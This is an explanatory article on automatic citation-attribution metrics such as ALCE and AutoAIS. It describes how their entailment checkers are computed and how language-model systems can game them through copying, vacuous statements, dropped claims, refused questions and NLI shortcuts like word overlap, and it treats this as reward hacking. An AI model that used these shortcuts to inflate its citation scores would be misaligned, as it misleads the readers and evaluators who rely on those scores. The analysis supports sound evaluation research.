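# Gaming automatic citation attribution metrics

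## How a citation score is computed

Automatic citation metrics measure how well the sources cited in a machine-written answer support its claims. They apply to systems built on large language models, such as Bing Chat and Perplexity, that answer questions and attach citations to their sentences. Checking those citations by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second model, the checker. It takes a sentence and the text it cites, and labels the sentence as supported or not supported. The citation score is an average computed from these labels.

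A high average does not guarantee that the sources support the answer well. The checker may wrongly accept a statement that its source does not support. It may also correctly accept a statement that has almost no content or copies the source word for word. Developers who select answers, use templates or train models to raise the score can end up with more statements of either kind, whether or not they mean to. The arithmetic of the score and the human standard behind it explain how this happens.

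An answer to the question of when the United States broke away from England might date the declaration of independence, with two references, and the Treaty of Paris, with a third. A reader who checks the references wants to find both dates there and avoid pages irrelevant to the sentence. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) measures the first with citation recall and the second with citation precision, in a benchmark named ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). The paper gives recall priority because it tracks whether the sources support the answer at all, while precision tracks whether the reader is spared superfluous passages.

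### The human standard

Both numbers approximate a judgment that a careful person could make. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, defined that judgment under the name Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. Their definition concerns a sentence *s* in a context *c*, where the context consists of the preceding sentences and a time *t*. The sentence meets the standard if and only if four conditions hold:

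1. Along with *s*, the system supplies a set *P* of parts of some body of text, for instance paragraphs of Wikipedia.
2. A reader can interpret *s* in the context *c*.
3. The explicature of *s* in *c* is a standalone proposition.
4. That explicature, read relative to the time *t*, is attributable to *P*.

An explicature is a paraphrase that keeps a sentence's meaning in context but can be understood without the surrounding text. A standalone proposition is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time is fixed. The last condition for attributing a sentence to a source *P* is that a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, ..." completed with the sentence's explicature.

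Rashkin and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation about George Harrison. A user asks what his first solo album was, then how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that reply on its own, but they can check its explicature, which is that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released. The explicature passes if the cited paragraph gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't have to state his age, because the hearer can work it out from the two dates. The shorter paraphrase "George Harrison was 25 years old" would fail the third condition because it doesn't specify the time it refers to.

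Human annotators apply the definition in two steps. They first see the system's output and any earlier conversation, with the source hidden, and decide whether they can interpret the output. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source kept annotators strict, because readers who can see the source tend to use it to fill gaps in the output. Annotators then see the source and decide whether it fully supports all the information in the output. Misleading wording, missing important context, or a slightly altered detail is enough for a "no". Five annotators judge each example, and their consensus decides the result.

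Even so, people bring different assumptions to a text. In one of the paper's examples, a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement to be checked is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The times do add up to 558, but whether the passage supports the statement depends on whether the hearer may assume that those three films make up the trilogy, and on whether the times all refer to the same edition.

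AIS also deliberately does not assess whether the source is true or trustworthy, and Rashkin and colleagues leave relevance and redundancy to other measures. A trivial statement with a matching source therefore meets the standard. Improving the checker cannot change this, because a checker that perfectly imitated the human annotator would accept the statement too.

### From annotator to entailment model

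Automated citation scoring builds on an older task, natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking generated text against its source, gives the usual three outcomes: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. A premise entails a hypothesis if someone who reads the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. For example, a premise that dates Harrison's first solo album to November 1968 entails that he released an album in the 1960s, contradicts a release date of 1971, and is neutral on whether the album sold well.

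When the cited text is the premise and the statement is the hypothesis, "the premise entails the hypothesis" is close to the AIS criterion, "according to the source, the statement holds". Citation scoring needs only a yes or a no, so it merges contradiction and neutrality into "not entailed". A source that refutes the statement therefore gets the same score as a source on an unrelated subject.

AutoAIS is the metric that puts an NLI model in the annotator's place. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, applied it to systems that return a short answer together with one supporting paragraph. Their human score is the share of questions for which a majority of five raters find the answer attributable. Their automatic score has the same form, with a classifier's output in place of the vote:

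AutoAIS score = (1/*n*) × the sum, over *n* questions, of the classifier's verdict (1 or 0)

The classifier was a version of T5, a Google language model, with 11 billion parameters. The researchers counted an answer as attributable if the classifier gave the positive label a probability of 0.5 or more. They gave it the question and answer together as the hypothesis, so the question supplied some of the context that an explicature would. Without the question, an answer like "25 years old" would give the model very little to test.

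Bohnet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the automatic and human scores across systems. On single questions, the correlation was much lower and more variable, and they warned against reading much into an individual verdict. They took AutoAIS from *RARR* (2022), which describes a method for finding evidence for a model's output and then editing the output to fit. *RARR* reports a correlation of 0.74 between the metric and human ratings. When the metric erred, it tended to pass sentences that the human raters had found unattributed.

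### The checker inside ALCE

ALCE uses a model known as TRUE, after the paper, but the paper's results come from a different model. *TRUE* reports results for an NLI model trained only on Adversarial NLI (ANLI). ALCE uses the publicly released version, whose model card, Hugging Face's *t5 xxl true nli mixture*, lists six other datasets that its developers used "instead of ANLI". The accuracy figures in *TRUE* therefore do not describe ALCE's checker. Rerunning the paper's tests on the released model would not be enough to measure its accuracy, because three of the test collections (FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS) also supplied training data for it.

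Of the six training sets, SNLI and MNLI are general collections of sentence pairs with entailment labels, and SciTail draws its pairs from science questions. For FEVER, annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia and then labelled whether Wikipedia supports or refutes them. For VitaminC, they wrote claims that a Wikipedia sentence supports before an edit and refutes after it, or the reverse. PAWS contains pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. In one pair, the first sentence has Tommy Lee producing tracks and Michael Beinhorn playing drums, and the second swaps their roles. Training on such pairs penalises a model for relying on shared vocabulary alone.

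TRUE takes a single line of text containing the word "premise" followed by the source, then the word "hypothesis" followed by the statement. It outputs 1 for entailment and 0 for everything else. TRUE was trained on English data and does worse on other languages. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran it on answers in five other languages and found that it agreed with human annotators 68.0% of the time on average. After machine translation into English, average agreement rose to 84.2%, and agreement for Bengali rose from 33.8% to 82.6%.

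ALCE takes 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list, and ELI5 has "how" and "why" questions from a Reddit forum. The systems under test search a corpus that Gao and colleagues cut into 100-word passages. They chose that length because short passages are easy for people to verify and more of them fit into a model's input. A statement may cite at most three passages, so the premise rarely exceeds about 300 words plus titles. Commercial systems that cite whole web pages give a checker far more text to handle.

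Each sentence of the answer counts as one statement (in QAMPARI, each item of the list). ALCE passes ordinary sentences to the checker as written, without the question or the preceding sentences. "He was 25 years old" would therefore go in with its pronoun unresolved. The title that ALCE places above each passage may help the checker identify "he", but the procedure has no step for working out the explicature, the statement's full meaning in context. The human annotators whom Gao and colleagues hired to validate the metric did see the question, so they had more context than the checker.

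### Recall and precision

Write φ(*p*, *h*) for the checker's verdict on premise *p* and hypothesis *h*, and let *C* be the list of passages that statement *s* cites. Citation recall belongs to the statement:

recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all passages in *C* joined together, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0

An answer's recall is the average of its statements' recall scores. Each statement is checked against all its cited passages joined together, so it can combine facts from several sources. Such a statement would fail if it were checked against one passage at a time.

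Citation precision belongs to the single citation and depends on a definition of irrelevance. A citation *c* is irrelevant to *s* if and only if both of these hold:

(a) φ(*c*, *s*) = 0

(b) φ(the other passages in *C* joined together, *s*) = 1

In words, the passage does not entail the statement alone, and the rest of the citations still entail it after someone removes that passage. Then:

precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

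The precision of an answer is the average over all its citations.

Without the requirement that recall be 1, a statement's citations to two unrelated passages would each receive full marks. Neither passage entails the statement alone, so (a) holds for both. But (b) fails for both, because the remaining passage does not entail the statement either.

The definition also deliberately allows redundant citations. If three passages each entail the statement on their own, all three count as precise. Gao and colleagues chose this because human writers often cite redundant sources for credibility, and readers of medical advice may want them. They acknowledge that the definition is too harsh in one respect, because a passage that supports part of a statement counts as irrelevant when the other citations already support all of it.

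Some later work combines citation precision and recall into a single score. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports citation F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is twice their product divided by their sum.

### A score worked by hand

The following answer is invented, and so are the passages. The verdicts are the ones that a checker should give if it works as intended. The question asks when George Harrison released his first solo album and how old he was. The system has four passages to cite:

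- Passage A gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and does not mention the album.
- Passage B identifies "Wonderwall Music" as his first solo album and dates it to November 1968.
- Passage C describes Beatles recording sessions from 1968.
- Passage D lists the Indian and Western instruments on "Wonderwall Music".

The answer has three statements and five citations:

1. George Harrison's first solo album was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. (Cites B and C.)
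2. Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" came out. (Cites A and B.)
3. Critics praised the mix of Indian and Western instruments on "Wonderwall Music". (Cites D.)

| Statement | Premise | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C joined | 1 | Recall is 1 |
| 1 | B alone | 1 | B is precise |
| 1 | C alone | 0 | Condition (a) holds for C |
| 1 | B, after removal of C | 1 | Condition (b) holds too; C is irrelevant |
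| 2 | A and B joined | 1 | Recall is 1 |
| 2 | A alone | 0 | Condition (a) holds for A |
| 2 | B, after removal of A | 0 | Condition (b) fails; A is precise |
| 2 | B alone | 0 | Condition (a) holds for B |
| 2 | A, after removal of B | 0 | Condition (b) fails; B is precise |
| 3 | D alone | 0 | Recall is 0, so D's precision is 0 |

Two of the three statements have a recall of 1, so citation recall is 2/3, or 66.7%. Three of the five citations count toward precision (B for the first statement, A and B for the second), so citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. F1 is 63.2%.

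If the checker wrongly accepts the third statement, perhaps because passage D mentions the same instruments, recall rises to 100% and precision to 80%, but the reader still has no evidence about critics. The scores are the same if the system replaces the third statement with "'Wonderwall Music' features musical instruments", again citing D, and the checker correctly accepts it. Nobody could tell from the two scores alone whether the checker made a mistake, the statement was empty, or the answer had found a real review.

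Published scores also depend on choices that the formulas leave open. Several appear in Hugging Face's *Citelab / citekit /evaluator /evaluator.py*, a third-party script that scores answers in the manner of ALCE. The script computes recall and precision for each answer and then averages over answers, so a one-sentence answer counts as much as a long one. If one answer has a single statement, which is supported, and another has three statements, only one of which is supported, averaging by answer gives a recall of 66.7%, while pooling the four statements would give 50%. By default the script also scores only the first three sentences of an answer, so an unsupported fourth sentence does not lower the score. Its main scoring function accepts a setting for rewriting sentences to make sense out of context, but the code only strips out the citation marks.

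### Newer checkers

Any model that can return a 1 or a 0 for a pair of texts can replace TRUE as φ in the formulas, and researchers have tried several. A newer NLI model is not always better. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) compared TRUE with TrueTeacher, a later model meant as an improvement, and TRUE's outputs matched the human annotations more closely. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of their 1s and 0s significantly reduced agreement with human judgment.

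Other researchers train models specifically to check claims against documents, and some of these models are small. AttrScore, a language model fine-tuned for this task, gives more than a binary verdict. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes its labels as distinguishing a source that contradicts a statement from one that doesn't cover it. Huang and colleagues trained their own checker on human labels of full, partial and no support, but they used it to filter training data and reported their results with TRUE. Test collections for such models have followed, including AttributionBench, which combines existing datasets of human attribution judgments.

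The third option is to prompt a general-purpose language model for the verdict. In 2023 Gao and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to recognise partial support and got poor results. Models have improved a great deal since, and prompting is now an ordinary choice; the Citelab script has a function that replaces the NLI model with a prompted one. *Sentence-grounded citations beat prompted citations on ALCE*, an undated post by the developer of a citation library, scores ALCE answers with two prompted models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The developer's method gained 4 to 7 points of F1 on ASQA and QAMPARI under both. Using a second judge is a sensible precaution when testing his own software, but both models come from Anthropic and may well make the same errors, which a model from another company would not.

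Researchers still disagree about how far to trust the newer checkers. *Verify with Caution* (2025) concludes that automatic AIS evaluators are "not yet reliable" out of the box for certain downstream uses, and *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* relies on human annotation instead of a proxy metric. Two papers may also report citation recall on ALCE with the same questions and formula but different checkers, one using TRUE and the other a prompted model. Unless someone scores the same answers with both checkers, a gap between the papers' scores could come from the answers or the checkers.

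## What counts as gaming a citation score

Gaming a citation score means raising it without giving the reader better-supported information, whether or not anyone intends that result.

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. Here the proxy is the citation score, and the true reward is what the reader gains from an answer that is actually supported.

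Their formal definition compares two measures. Write J₁(π) for the true reward that a policy π (a way of behaving) earns on average, and J₂(π) for its proxy reward. The two measures are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

That is, the measures rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three rooms equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't occur, because the kitchen is never worth more than a room that counts. A citation score is closer to the attic-only reward because it leaves out whether the answer addresses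 the question and how much it says, which together matter to a reader at least as much as support does.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Almost any useful score is therefore hackable in principle, so the result does little to help a developer assess a particular system. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test, in which reward hacking has occurred if optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward leaves the true reward lower than it was under a base policy. For citations, the natural base is the same system before anyone tuned it on the score. Both definitions require the true reward to fall. Gaming a citation score also includes cases where the score rises but the reader's evidence stays the same, since anyone who sees only the score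 would mistake that for progress.

Neither definition mentions intent. Skalse and colleagues treat any search process that tends to move towards a higher proxy reward as optimisation. Their examples include universities that deliberately reject their most qualified applicants to look selective, but also a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups, controlled by software that has no intent. A developer who tries five prompts and keeps the one with the best citation score is also running a search, even if they sincerely want better citations.

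### Errors and disagreements that are not gaming

Suppose that a checker gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of statements. A system with 60% of its statements supported would have an expected recall of 58%, and one with 80% supported would have an expected recall of 74%. Both scores are too low, but the ranking is correct, and neither system can exploit the errors by writing differently. Someone can exploit them by generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, because this favours answers whose scores were raised by the checker's errors.

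Systematic bias depends on the kind of statement or citation. For example, ALCE's harshness towards partly supporting citations lowers the scores of systems that cite generously, without any gaming. A bias towards acceptance likewise inflates scores without gaming, until a developer's choices or a training process shift the answers towards statements the checker accepts too easily.

Careful readers sometimes disagree about whether a source supports a statement, as with the three running times that may or may not add up to a trilogy. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, collected three sets of human judgments on each of 250 question-and-answer pairs. Pairs of annotators agreed more than 82% of the time, which is high but still leaves room for many disputed cases. When careful readers disagree about a citation, a checker that marks it "supported"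 has not made a false acceptance.

### False support and empty support

A gamed score can rest on false support, where the checker wrongly marks a statement as supported, or on empty support, where the checker is right but the statement copies the source or says very little. To tell which, a careful person has to compare the statement with its source. If the source doesn't back the statement, the support is false. Otherwise, the person still needs to consider what the statement tells the reader.

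In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) turn that further question into two measurements. The first is a sentence's copy share, the fraction of its words that belong to verbatim matches with the source passages, counting only matches of some minimum length. The sentence counts as copied above a set threshold and as authored below it. The second is whether the sentence is vacuous, meaning that the checker accepts it when the question replaces the passages as the premise. Their example is "The song was released", in answer to a question about a song. Because the same checker makes this judgment, its mistakes carry over into the vacuity test.

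Vacuous statements pass citation recall because it tests only whether the cited quotes entail the statement, so a statement can drop nearly all of its source's detail. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) distinguishes an entailed sentence *u*, which conveys no more than its cited quotes *Q* (*Q* ⇒ *u*), from a paraphrased one, which conveys the same information (*Q* ⇔ *u*).

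Copying raises the score because copied sentences are rarely wrong about their source. In human labels that Pham and colleagues analysed, 12.2% of authored sentences were unsupported, against 1.9% of copied ones. Let *s*ₐ and *s*꜀ be the support rates of authored and copied sentences, and ρ the share of sentences that are copied. The share of supported sentences is then

R = *s*ₐ + ρ(*s*꜀ − *s*ₐ)

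With those labels, *s*ₐ is 87.8% and *s*꜀ is 98.1%. Raising ρ from 40% to 70% lifts R from 91.9% to 95.0%, but the reliability of the sentences the system writes itself doesn't change. The paper names two other shortcuts, writing less and writing emptier sentences. Training on a checker's verdict can produce all three.

### ALCE's shortcut test

Gao and colleagues tested pure copying on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. One mock system returned the top retrieved passage as its answer and cited that passage. Another returned only the passage's first two sentences.

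| Answer | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, given five passages | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 63.0 |
| Top passage | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| First two sentences of top passage | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

(ChatGPT's precision is 72.5 in the paper's main results.) Fluency here is measured with MAUVE, which compares how closely a set of machine-written texts resembles human ones. Correctness is the share of the dataset's short answers that appear word for word in the output. The two-sentence answers score 25 points higher than ChatGPT's on citation recall but contain fewer than half as many of the correct answers. A proxy is hackable when its score can rise like this while correctness falls.

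Gao and colleagues conclude that fluency, correctness and citation quality together resist such shortcuts, since the full passage fails on fluency and the two sentences fail on correctness. The argument is strong for ELI5, the Reddit questions, where the top passage scores 3.0 on correctness against ChatGPT's 12.0. It is weaker for the full passage on ASQA, which scores higher on correctness than Vicuna-13B (31.9), one of the real systems in the paper, so only the fluency score detects the shortcut. The paper attributes the low fluency to length, because passages have 100 words and human answers in ASQA average 65. A passage trimmed to about 65 words might pass on fluency and keep much of its correctness. The researchers use MAUVE, the fluency metric, mainly as a sanity check because it is sensitive to length, and GPT-4 scores only 38.4 on it for ELI5.

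The defence fails when someone reports only citation scores, because both mock systems then beat ChatGPT. Reporting correctness as well requires reference answers, which a company monitoring live user questions seldom has.

### Citation quality and perceived usefulness

Liu and colleagues examined how copying makes answers worse for readers. They collected answers to 1,450 queries from four commercial search engines in February and March 2023, and 34 annotators judged them. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Annotators also rated how helpful and informative each answer was, from 1 to 5. They measured overlap with the source using BLEU, which counts shared word sequences.

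| Engine | Citation precision | Citation recall | Perceived utility | Overlap with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5 | 58.7 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7 | 68.7 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0 | 67.6 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6 | 11.1 | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Across the four engines, citation precision had a correlation of −0.96 with perceived utility and 0.80 with overlap between the answer and its sources. Liu and colleagues suggest that a source nearly always supports text copied from it, but the copied text may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

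Four engines are too few to establish a correlation, and their utility ratings span only 0.28 of a point. The link between copying and precision depends on Bing Chat. Among the other three engines, the same averages give a correlation of about −0.4. The audit is good evidence that Bing Chat combined heavy copying with high precision and the lowest utility, but weak evidence that these go together in general.

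Worledge and colleagues later ran a human evaluation of seven systems on 480 queries. The systems ranged from lists of source excerpts, through quotations and paraphrases, to free writing. Toward the free-writing end, perceived utility rose by up to 200% and the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50%, so there was again a trade-off. But citation precision stayed between 95% and 100% in all five systems the researchers built themselves, which selected source quotes first and then wrote the answer from them. High precision therefore doesn't have to make answers less useful, although the 2023 audit might suggest that it does.

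User ratings can't replace the citation score either. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 public votes between pairs of answers from models with web search. Supporting citations were associated with winning a vote (coefficient 0.285), but irrelevant citations were associated with it almost as strongly (0.273). The analysis is correlational, and a language model judged the citations in roughly 800 conversations.

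Expert voters seem harder to sway with irrelevant citations. *SciArena* (2025) ran a similar analysis of researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions and found a coefficient of 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradicting ones. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. They did not measure whether the citations supported the claims. A developer who tunes a public product on its users' votes could still gain by adding irrelevant citations.

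### Hard cases

When someone asks for the exact wording of a medicine's dosage instructions, copying is not gaming, because it gives the reader what they asked for in a form that is easy to check. Worledge and colleagues found that annotators verified quoted sentences fastest, and that merely rewording the quotes raised checking time by over 40%. But the quotation's perfect score doesn't show how reliable the system is when it writes its own sentences, so using that score to rank the system above one that paraphrases would be misleading.

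A paraphrase that drops "may" is harder to classify. Suppose a source says a drug may cause drowsiness and the answer says that it does. The statement fails the AIS standard, so a checker that accepts it has made a false acceptance. But the hedged sentence would normally have passed too, so dropping the hedge would not usually have raised the score. Dropping the hedge becomes gaming if unhedged sentences score better than hedged ones and a selection or training process favours them for that reason.

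Some systems omit every claim they cannot source. If an answer has ten statements, seven of them supported, deleting the other three raises recall from 70% to 100%. This helps the reader, who keeps the seven supported statements and no longer risks believing the rest. Pham and colleagues point out that dropping risky sentences makes none of the remaining ones more reliable, so the higher score does not show that the system has become better at writing supported statements. The change counts as gaming if the deleted statements contained the answer to the question, because recall is then perfect even though the reader has lost the answer. Refusing whole questions raises the same problem. NeevaAI declined 22.7% of the queries in the 2023 audit, while the other engines declined less than 0.5%. Liu and colleagues warned that declining difficult queries could improve a system's results on the rest,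 although they did not find this in practice.

Tuning on the metric can also bring real improvement. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On ELI5, automatic recall rose from 52.8% to 63.0%, and human-judged recall rose from 50.8% to 59.7%. On ASQA, automatic recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, and human-judged recall rose from 74.7% to 79.3%. Because support improved on both datasets, the selection was not reward hacking by the test in *Correlated Proxies*. But on ASQA, human-judged recall rose only 4.6 points, compared with 8.6 for automatic recall. The human sample was small, so this gap is a rough estimate, but a system can improve and still have an inflated score.

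## Word overlap and training-data artefacts in entailment models

A checker's errors are easiest to exploit when they follow a pattern, and researchers have documented several patterns in the errors of NLI models. These models learn from pairs of texts that people have labelled, and they can pick up any feature that tends to accompany a label, even one unrelated to entailment. If most training pairs with many words in common are labelled "entailment", a model that only counts shared words will get most of those pairs right, and it will do equally well on test pairs from the same collection. Its weakness shows up only on pairs that share many words without one text entailing the other.

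### Guessing the label without the source

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI, two of the six datasets used to train TRUE, the model ALCE uses as its checker. Each worker saw a premise, which in SNLI was a photo caption, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely false (contradiction).

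In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that looks only at single words and pairs of neighbouring words, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets with a neural network. If the label depended only on how the premise and hypothesis relate, neither model should have done better than always guessing the most common label.

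| Dataset | Most common label (% correct) | Gururangan and colleagues, no premise | Poliak and colleagues, no premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |
| SciTail | 60.0 | not tested | 66.6 |

SciTail, another of TRUE's training sets, takes its hypotheses from existing science questions and answers, so a dataset can leak some information about its labels even when nobody wrote the hypotheses to fit them. Poliak and colleagues found leaks in six of their ten datasets. In the other four, the network did no better than guessing the most common label.

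The leaks come from the workers' habits. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. Its entailed hypothesis mentions "at least three people" on a loading dock, the neutral one adds that she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradictory one contains the word "not". Workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by replacing specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". Entailed hypotheses also tended to be shorter.

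Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word *w* points to a label *l* with a simple ratio:

p(*l* | *w*) = hypotheses with word *w* and label *l* / all hypotheses with word *w*

In SNLI, all 52 hypotheses containing "nobody" were contradictions. So were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping", probably because a worker can contradict almost any activity by saying the person is asleep. Of the 20 hypotheses containing "instrument", 90% were entailments.

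Models that are given the premise also benefit from these cues. Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair easy if fastText had predicted its label correctly and hard if it had not, then tested three strong NLI models of the time on both kinds. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. A model that relied only on fastText's cues would have failed nearly all the hard pairs, so DIIN was also using the premise, but its overall accuracy overstated its ability at inference.

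Citation scoring treats both contradiction and neutrality as "not supported", so word cues for either label cause false rejections, while cues for entailment cause false acceptances. For example, if a source says that a committee rejected a proposal, a checker that relies on negation words might reject the correct statement that the committee did not approve it. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that negation cues are stronger than entailment cues. A model without access to the premise had an average confidence of 0.84 on its typical contradiction words ("not", "nobody", "no", "never") but only 0.58 on its typical entailment words. This suggests that wording alone should cause more false rejections than false acceptances.

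General words are also a partly legitimate cue for entailment. "There are animals outdoors" follows from more captions than "Two dogs are running through a field". A checker that favours general statements will therefore often be right, and a system that writes them will score well with claims that are supported but contain little information.

Using language models in place of crowd workers doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained classifiers on hypotheses written by language models, again without the premises, and the classifiers were more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They worked much better on hypotheses from other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that different language models produce similar patterns. This matters for newer checkers because some are trained on synthetic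 data.

### Accepting a statement because it reuses the source's words

A model can also look at both texts and still compare them badly. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three rules of thumb that a model might use instead of working out what the sentences mean:

- Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
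- Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

The researchers filled in templates to make 30,000 sentence pairs. The heuristic gives the right answer for half of these and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers then tested four models trained on MNLI. The strongest was BERT, a Google language model with about 100 million parameters, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test.

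| Heuristic | Example where it misleads | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is right | BERT's accuracy where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

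Random guessing would score 50% in every cell. BERT averaged about 55% over the whole test because it labelled nearly everything as entailment. The other three models did even worse on most of the misleading pairs.

McCoy and colleagues tested people on HANS to check whether its odd sentences made it too hard. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on pairs with and without entailment (75% and 77%), whereas BERT's errors nearly all went in one direction, an imbalance that difficulty alone would not explain.

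The training data explains much of entailment models' reliance on word overlap. In MNLI, 2,158 examples support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation without giving up the first.

### The same errors in citations

The invented sources and statements below illustrate how these shortcuts could cause false acceptances. The last column gives BERT's accuracy on HANS pairs of the same type, where any exist.

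| Error | Source | Statement | BERT on similar HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | Northfield Bank sued Harlan Mills in 2014. | Harlan Mills sued Northfield Bank in 2014. | 0% |
| Wrong subject | The company that bought the factory closed in 2009. | The factory closed in 2009. | 1% |
| Lost condition | If the council approves the plan, the bridge will reopen in May. | The bridge will reopen in May. | 0% |
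| Lost attribution | The union said that the manager ignored the warnings. | The manager ignored the warnings. | 22% |
| Moved date | The bridge opened in 1932 and closed for repairs in 1987. | The bridge opened in 1987. | none |
| Changed number | The trial enrolled 412 patients. | The trial enrolled 421 patients. | none |
| Correlation restated as a cause | People who drank more coffee had lower rates of depression. | Drinking more coffee lowered rates of depression. | none |

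A system that writes answers by trimming and recombining source sentences could easily make the first five errors, because those statements use only words from the source. The changed number adds one new token, and the causal claim changes only a few words.

Premises in HANS are single sentences, while a statement in ALCE may cite up to 300 words. A longer source has more words for a statement to match, and those words may come from sentences about different things. A checker that relied on overlap would therefore have more chances to make mistakes, although HANS doesn't measure how many.

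### PAWS and VitaminC as remedies

These figures describe 2019 models trained on a single dataset. TRUE was also trained on PAWS and VitaminC, which are designed to make such shortcuts fail. Similar training has worked before. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, enlarging it by about 8%, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in every category.

The improvement didn't always carry over to new kinds of sentence. The researchers retrained BERT several times, each time leaving out some sentence types and then testing on them. BERT still got every swap of subject and object right, and 98% of the pairs in which somebody "said that" something happened. But it got only 8% right on one type with "and", in which, for example, "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail that the presidents saw the tourists. It also failed every pair in which a passive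 premise entailed the active hypothesis. The training data still had passive premises without entailment, so BERT may have learned a new shortcut, that passive premises never entail anything.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) has 108,463 sentence pairs, making it much larger than the HANS-like additions, and it is also more natural. Zhang, Baldridge and He started from real sentences and swapped words of the same type, such as two place names, using a language model to keep only fluent results. They also translated sentences into German and back, which tends to change the wording but keep the meaning. Five people judged whether each pair meant the same thing.

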